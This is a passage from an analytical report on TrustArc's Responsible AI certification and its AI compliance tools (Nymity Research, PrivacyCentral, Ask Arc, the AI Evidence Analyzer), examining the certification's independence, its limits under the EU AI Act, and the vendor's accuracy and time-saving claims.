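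### The TRUSTe Responsible AI Certification

A company that wants to show its safeguards to customers can apply for the TRUSTe Responsible AI Certification. The certification's seven criteria have the same names as the template's labels, and both follow the characteristics of trustworthy AI in the NIST AI RMF. The summaries below come from TrustArc's *Responsible AI Certification*.

| Criterion | What TrustArc expects |
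|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Consistent, accurate performance in real conditions |
| Explainable and interpretable | Decisions that users and regulators can understand |
| Accountable and transparent | Governance built into company policy, and ways for people to challenge decisions |
| Privacy-enhanced | Data protection in development, training and operation |
| Fair, with risk of harmful bias managed | Active steps to find and address discrimination |
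| Safe | Continuous monitoring to protect life, health and the environment |
| Secure and resilient | Protection against attacks and failures, with contingency plans |

A TrustArc employee first guides the applicant company through an assessment. TrustArc then reports the gaps and advises the company on closing them, sometimes with policy templates. If the company succeeds, it receives the TRUSTe seal and a letter of attestation. TrustArc reviews the company every year and offers a service for resolving privacy disputes.

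TrustArc's *TRUSTe Data Privacy Certification Standards* place holders of the AI seal under the general rules for its certifications. An October 2023 version of those rules, TrustArc's *Assurance Program Governance Standards* (2023), predates the AI seal but shows how certification works. Under that version, TrustArc relies on the participant's questionnaire answers and supporting evidence, and withdraws certification if the participant doesn't complete the annual review by the anniversary of its certification. The annual review rule deserves the most attention because the 2014 FTC case involved missed reviews.

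Early holders of the certification were mostly advertising and business data companies. DoubleVerify, which measures online advertising, was the first, as destinationCRM (2024) reported on 23 April. The programme had launched less than four weeks earlier, so the review was either quick or had begun before the launch. Integral Ad Science, another advertising measurement firm, was also among the first, according to MediaNews4U, and ZoomInfo was third, according to MarTech Series' *ZoomInfo Achieves First-of-Its-Kind Responsible AI Certification from TrustArc*.

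The recruitment software company ICIMS followed in March 2025. That August, Treasure Data (2025) announced its certification and named two products that met the standard, AI Agent Foundry and Audience Agent. A buyer of another Treasure Data product would need to ask whether the certification covers it.

### How independent the certification is

TrustArc tells prospective customers that certification signals an "independently reviewed" AI programme. TrustArc is independent in that it is a separate company from the applicant, but it can sell the applicant the assessment software, advise it on fixing the gaps and then award the seal. Refusing the seal could upset a software customer.

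TrustArc has responded publicly to this concern for two of its other seals, which certify companies under international privacy rules. In its *APEC Renewal Application 2024* (2024), TrustArc explained that a separate Assurance Team, under its Chief Assurance Officer, makes all decisions on those seals, while staff under another executive provide consulting and technical services. It also promised to tell the programme's oversight panel when a certified company bought consulting, or technical services unrelated to its certification. It added that US trademark law requires it to apply certification standards impartially and that the FTC could act if it didn't.

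The panel, with officials from the United States, Singapore and Japan, accepted these safeguards. It also confirmed receiving "numerous notifications" of such services over the years, according to the Global CBPR Forum's *Accountability Agent Application Materials and APEC Joint Oversight Panel Recommendation Report* (2024). That is reasonable evidence that TrustArc separates the two jobs for those privacy seals, but the panel didn't examine the AI seal.

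The same Assurance Team may well handle the AI seal. In Treasure Data's announcement, TrustArc's Chief Assurance Officer praised the company's "leadership role" and recommended vendors with its level of dedication. It is awkward for an executive in charge of certification decisions to promote a certified customer. A buyer who relies on the seal could ask who made the decision, what evidence they examined beyond the questionnaire, and whether the holder also buys TrustArc's software or advice.

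### Why the seal is not a conformity assessment

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before its provider puts it on the market. For most Annex III uses, the provider does this assessment itself. Some biometric systems need a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has designated. The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking.

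TrustArc instead reviews AI governance against its own criteria, which combine principles from the Act with NIST, OECD and ISO material. The Act presumes that a system complies if it follows the relevant harmonised European standards, and TrustArc's criteria are not among those standards. If ICIMS launched a new applicant-ranking tool in the EU after 2 December 2027, the tool would need a conformity assessment even with the seal.

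The retailer buying that tool should therefore ask for the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. The seal could still help the retailer compare vendors, particularly if the vendor also shares TrustArc's findings.

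## Tracking AI laws and using TrustArc's AI assistants

A company's AI records and assessments can go out of date when the law changes. Customers can monitor new laws in Nymity Research, TrustArc's legal library, and track their response in PrivacyCentral, which breaks each law into separate requirements. TrustArc also offers AI features that answer legal questions, fill in records, rate evidence and start assessments. These features can reduce a team's searching and typing, but TrustArc's contract makes the customer responsible for checking the output.

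### What Nymity Research contains

For a team following AI law, the most useful parts of the library are:

- legal summaries, which the law firm Morrison Foerster writes, according to TRUSTe's *Legal Summaries*
- tables that compare laws across countries, topic by topic
- alerts about new laws, amendments and enforcement, available as daily emails
- AI topic pages, which cover the EU AI Act and Colorado's AI Act
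- templates, including AI governance checklists

In 2026, TrustArc added AI-written summaries to one of the comparison tables, as its *Default GPC, AI Law Comparisons, Multilingual DSR Intake, and Smarter Assessment Workflows* explains. A user who selects several countries gets an overview of the main similarities and differences. The table itself is still worth reading, because a short summary can easily leave out an exception.

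TrustArc's figures for the size of its library and of PrivacyCentral vary. The table draws on its announcements, its *Nymity Research* and *PrivacyCentral* pages, and an undated article, *Compare Privacy Laws Across Jurisdictions Without a Legal Degree*.

| Content | Published figures |
|---|---|
| Nymity Research references | About 46,000 (March 2024); over 50,000 (December 2025) |
| Nymity Research templates | Over 800 (article from 2025 or later); over 200 (November 2026) |
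| PrivacyCentral controls | Over 19,000 (late 2024); over 22,000 (May 2025); over 20,000 (September 2026) |
| PrivacyCentral laws and standards | Over 130 (late 2024); over 125 (May 2025); over 140 (September 2026) |

TrustArc may count differently from page to page. A buyer will learn more by checking whether the library has the laws it needs.

### How PrivacyCentral breaks laws into controls

A control is a safeguard that a law or standard requires, such as a procedure for human oversight. For each control, the team answers questions, attaches evidence and assigns tasks to close any gap.

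TrustArc groups similar requirements from different laws into over 1,200 "common controls". The team answers each common control once, and the answer counts for every law in the group. Customers can also copy answers, files and tasks from one subsidiary to another. Both features save work but can spread mistakes. If the retailer's French subsidiary wrongly reports that recruiters can override the applicant-ranking tool, its German subsidiary could copy the error along with the evidence.

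AI is a small part of PrivacyCentral. TrustArc's *Privacy Central* (2025), a list from July of that year, has about 120 entries, nine of which concern AI: the EU AI Act, Colorado's and Utah's AI laws, Singapore's AI framework, the OECD's AI principles, and the NIST AI RMF, which has four entries. By February 2026, TrustArc had added ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI, according to its *Privacy Central* (2026).

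### Tracing the Digital Omnibus through TrustArc

The Digital Omnibus is a good test of how a legal change affects a customer's work in PrivacyCentral. It postponed the high-risk duties, so PrivacyCentral needs a new date for them. It also softened the AI literacy duty, which requires rewording a control, and added new bans, which require at least one new control.

| Where to look | What to check | What TrustArc says is automatic |
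|---|---|---|
| Nymity Research | The entries on the EU AI Act give the new date | Alerts flag recent changes |
| PrivacyCentral controls | The literacy control has the softer wording, and the new bans appear | TrustArc updates the controls for the customer |
| PrivacyCentral tasks | High-risk tasks no longer have an August 2026 deadline | Library updates become tasks |
| Saved templates and company policies | The old deadline is gone | Nothing |
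| Completed assessments | No answer relies on the old rules | Nothing |

TrustArc's in-house experts update the laws and controls, according to TrustArc's *How PrivacyCentral Helps You Keep Pace with Global Privacy Laws*. The PrivacyCentral page lists monitoring regulatory changes as an AI feature. Both could be true if the AI finds changes and the experts write them up.

TrustArc is less clear about how research becomes tasks. On its Nymity Research page, the company promises that new obligations become assigned work "without anyone re-entering them", but it doesn't explain who gets the task, whether someone at TrustArc or the customer approves it first, or what happens to existing tasks. A postponement creates no new obligation, so the retailer's old high-risk tasks could show as overdue.

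It would be a worse mistake for the pharmacy chain to postpone every AI Act task after hearing that the EU has delayed the Act. The chain could then miss the transparency duties for its chatbot, which have applied since 2 August 2026. Whoever edits the deadlines should therefore check each one against the regulation.

### Answering legal questions

The NymityAI chatbot answers legal questions using Nymity Research, while Ask Arc can also search a company's own data in TrustArc. For example, a user can ask Ask Arc which systems store customer identifiers and what their risk scores are.

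TrustArc's *NymityAI Overview* says the chatbot is "trained on" more than 40,000 pieces of TrustArc's content. This probably means that the software finds relevant library entries and sends them to a general-purpose model, which writes the answer, not that TrustArc trained its own model. The terms of use that TrustArc (2025) issued in November describe calls to outside models and name Microsoft as NymityAI's provider.

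A user can catch the model misreading a correct entry by opening the citation, but if the entry is out of date, the citation will appear to confirm the wrong answer, so the user has to check the law itself. In its article on comparing laws, TrustArc says that relying on expert-written material helps NymityAI avoid "hallucinations", or invented facts, but even if that's right, it wouldn't prevent errors caused by outdated entries.

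Answers about the company's own systems depend on its records. If the retailer asks Ask Arc which of its systems use AI, the answer could omit every system whose AI usage indicator is blank. The retailer should compare the answer with a list from another source, such as the purchasing department.

### Filling in records

TrustArc has separate AI tools for filling in records of systems or vendors and records of business processes. For a system or vendor, the user enters its name, the AI searches for information, and the user chooses which fields to keep. For a business process, the user describes it in plain language and confirms which systems it uses. The AI then suggests the data, purposes, people involved, recipients, retention period, security controls and systems that use AI, according to TrustArc's *Creating a Business Process Record using AI*. TrustArc tells users to review every field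 before submitting the record.

A search by product name can't show how a particular customer uses it. The same recruitment software might rank applicants at one company and just schedule interviews at another, and only the first use is high-risk under the Act. So someone who knows the retailer's hiring process needs to check the purpose and the other fields that affect the AI risk score.

A wrong entry can also prevent an assessment. TrustArc's *Adding Automation Rules* explains how customers can write rules that recommend a questionnaire or mark a record as needing none. Suppose the retailer has a rule that skips assessments for "staff administration", and the AI suggests that purpose for the ranking tool. If nobody corrects the suggestion, the record's "Start Assessment" button changes to "Not Required".

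These rules can use fields such as purpose, data type, location and inherent risk, but not the AI usage indicator. A company that wants a rule for all its AI systems could tag each one "AI" and base the rule on the tag.

### Rating evidence

The AI Evidence Analyzer compares a document with the text of a PrivacyCentral control and the law it cites. It then gives a score, a rating and suggestions for improvement. The feature is off by default, and the customer turns it on for individual laws.

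TrustArc defines a "Good" rating as moderate coverage with "notable gaps remaining". Only "Excellent" means that the evidence has no significant gaps, so a manager who treats "Good" as a pass could leave a requirement unmet.

The analyzer also can't tell whether staff follow a document. The retailer could get an "Excellent" rating for a well-written policy that lets recruiters override the ranking tool, even if the software has no override button. A reviewer needs to check that the override works. If a control still has the old wording on AI literacy, the analyzer could also mark down a policy that meets the current law.

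Users can't change the AI's rating, although TrustArc's *Generative AI for Regulatory Compliance* advises companies to give a compliance officer or ethics committee the authority to override AI output. The harm is limited because the rating doesn't affect the overall effectiveness measures and users can still set each control's effectiveness score. But a wrong "Excellent" rating could lead a busy reviewer to enter a high score.

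### Creating records and connecting other assistants

In 2026, TrustArc enabled Ask Arc to act on requests. According to TrustArc's *Arc Intelligence* product page, a user can describe a customer support process in one sentence and Ask Arc "creates the record directly" in the inventory. It can also add a vendor, start a vendor risk assessment from an approved template, or produce a report for an audit.

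TrustArc says every action is "designed around human approval" but doesn't show when the user approves it. A preview of each field before Ask Arc saves the record would be a much stronger check than a single confirmation button, which might let the user approve a purpose or data type without seeing it. A customer can test how approval works by asking Ask Arc to create a dummy record. Before starting an assessment, the user should also check the vendor, the template and the recipient. If Ask Arc picks the wrong template, the vendor could answer every question and still leave out what the retailer needs to know.

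The other addition is support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI assistants to outside data and tools. Ask Arc can use it to read data from other systems, such as open tasks in the project tracker Jira. Outside assistants, including Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, can use it to read TrustArc data.

TrustArc says these connections keep its existing access controls and logs. That makes permissions more important, because an employee with too much access could now retrieve records through a chatbot. TrustArc also says that no external model trains on the customer's data. A customer that chooses an outside assistant should also check its contract with that provider.

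TrustArc's September 2026 terms prohibit "automated, scripted, or programmatic querying" that no individual user started. A retailer that sets up its own AI agent to query Ask Arc every night could break this rule. TrustArc may also slow or suspend access after unusually heavy use, so relying on Ask Arc alone just before a deadline is risky.

### Which outside models the features use

TrustArc's November 2025 terms contain two lists of AI providers, and they disagree about Ask Arc. One names Anthropic for the US and Amazon's Bedrock service for the EU, while the other names OpenAI. The September 2026 terms drop both lists and refer customers to TrustArc's list of sub-processors, the outside companies that handle customer data. TrustArc's *Sub-Processors and Affiliates* (2026), last updated in October, gives these companies for the AI features:

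| Company | Role |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | Hosts the language model on Azure |
| Google | Generates images with Gemini |
| Amazon Web Services | Searches the web |
| Daytona | Runs AI-generated code in isolation |
| LangChain | Monitors and traces AI activity |
| MongoDB and Pinecone | Support searches by meaning |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list. Azure offers models from several developers, so the Microsoft entry doesn't show which model answers a question. The help page for the AI Evidence Analyzer still lists GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. TrustArc may run that model through Azure, or the page may be out of date.

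Customers that need the model's name and version should ask TrustArc for them. They should also subscribe to TrustArc's notices about new sub-processors, which it sends at least 30 days in advance, and add Ask Arc to their own AI inventories.

### Time savings and accuracy

A TrustArc demo page, also titled *Arc Intelligence*, advertises 96% less time on regulatory research, 35% lower costs for proving compliance and 80% less time to build a data inventory. It doesn't explain how TrustArc measured these savings.

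TrustArc has strengthened its inventory claim since May 2025, when it said that automatic filling cut manual effort "by up to 80%" (TrustArc, 2025). The demo page omits "up to" and applies the figure to building the whole inventory. The PrivacyCentral page reports a "75% improvement" in the time customers need to comply with a law, but the cut it describes, from eight weeks to three, is about 63%.

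The savings also depend on how much checking the figures include. If a legal question used to take an hour, a 96% cut would reduce it to about two and a half minutes. If the user then spends 15 minutes reading the cited sources, the saving falls to about 71%. That is still a large saving, but the checking time should be counted because, in its September 2026 terms, TrustArc tells customers to review all AI output carefully and says they must not rely on it for decisions without human oversight. TrustArc also accepts no responsibility for the output's accuracy.

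The 2025 terms also advised customers not to enter sensitive or proprietary information into the AI features. TrustArc has since removed that advice, which would have been hard to follow with an assistant that reads a company's own records.

Some of the customer praise needs context. On the Arc Intelligence product page, Hilary Wandall, chief ethics and compliance officer at Dun & Bradstreet, says the new features cut work that took many hours to a few minutes. The product page doesn't mention that Wandall used to be TrustArc's general counsel, as Bracy reported in 2019, or that Wandall brought the idea for PrivacyCentral to the company, as IAPP's *TrustArc releases end-to-end privacy management solution* reports. The demo page quotes a compliance executive at Integral Ad Science, but TrustArc had published the same praise in May 2025, seven months before it released Arc.

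None of these pages gives an error rate for NymityAI or Ask Arc. The best-known test of similar products is *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), by Magesh and colleagues at Stanford. They asked more than 200 legal questions of research assistants from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which also search a legal library before answering. Each assistant gave false or wrongly sourced answers to between 17% and 33% of the questions.

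Those rates may not apply to TrustArc. The researchers tested older models in 2024 and asked about US law, where an answer often depends on finding and interpreting court decisions. The task is easier for NymityAI when an expert has already summarised the relevant rule. A customer could get more relevant evidence by asking NymityAI 20 or 30 questions that the customer's lawyers can already answer, including several on dates and duties that the Digital Omnibus changed.
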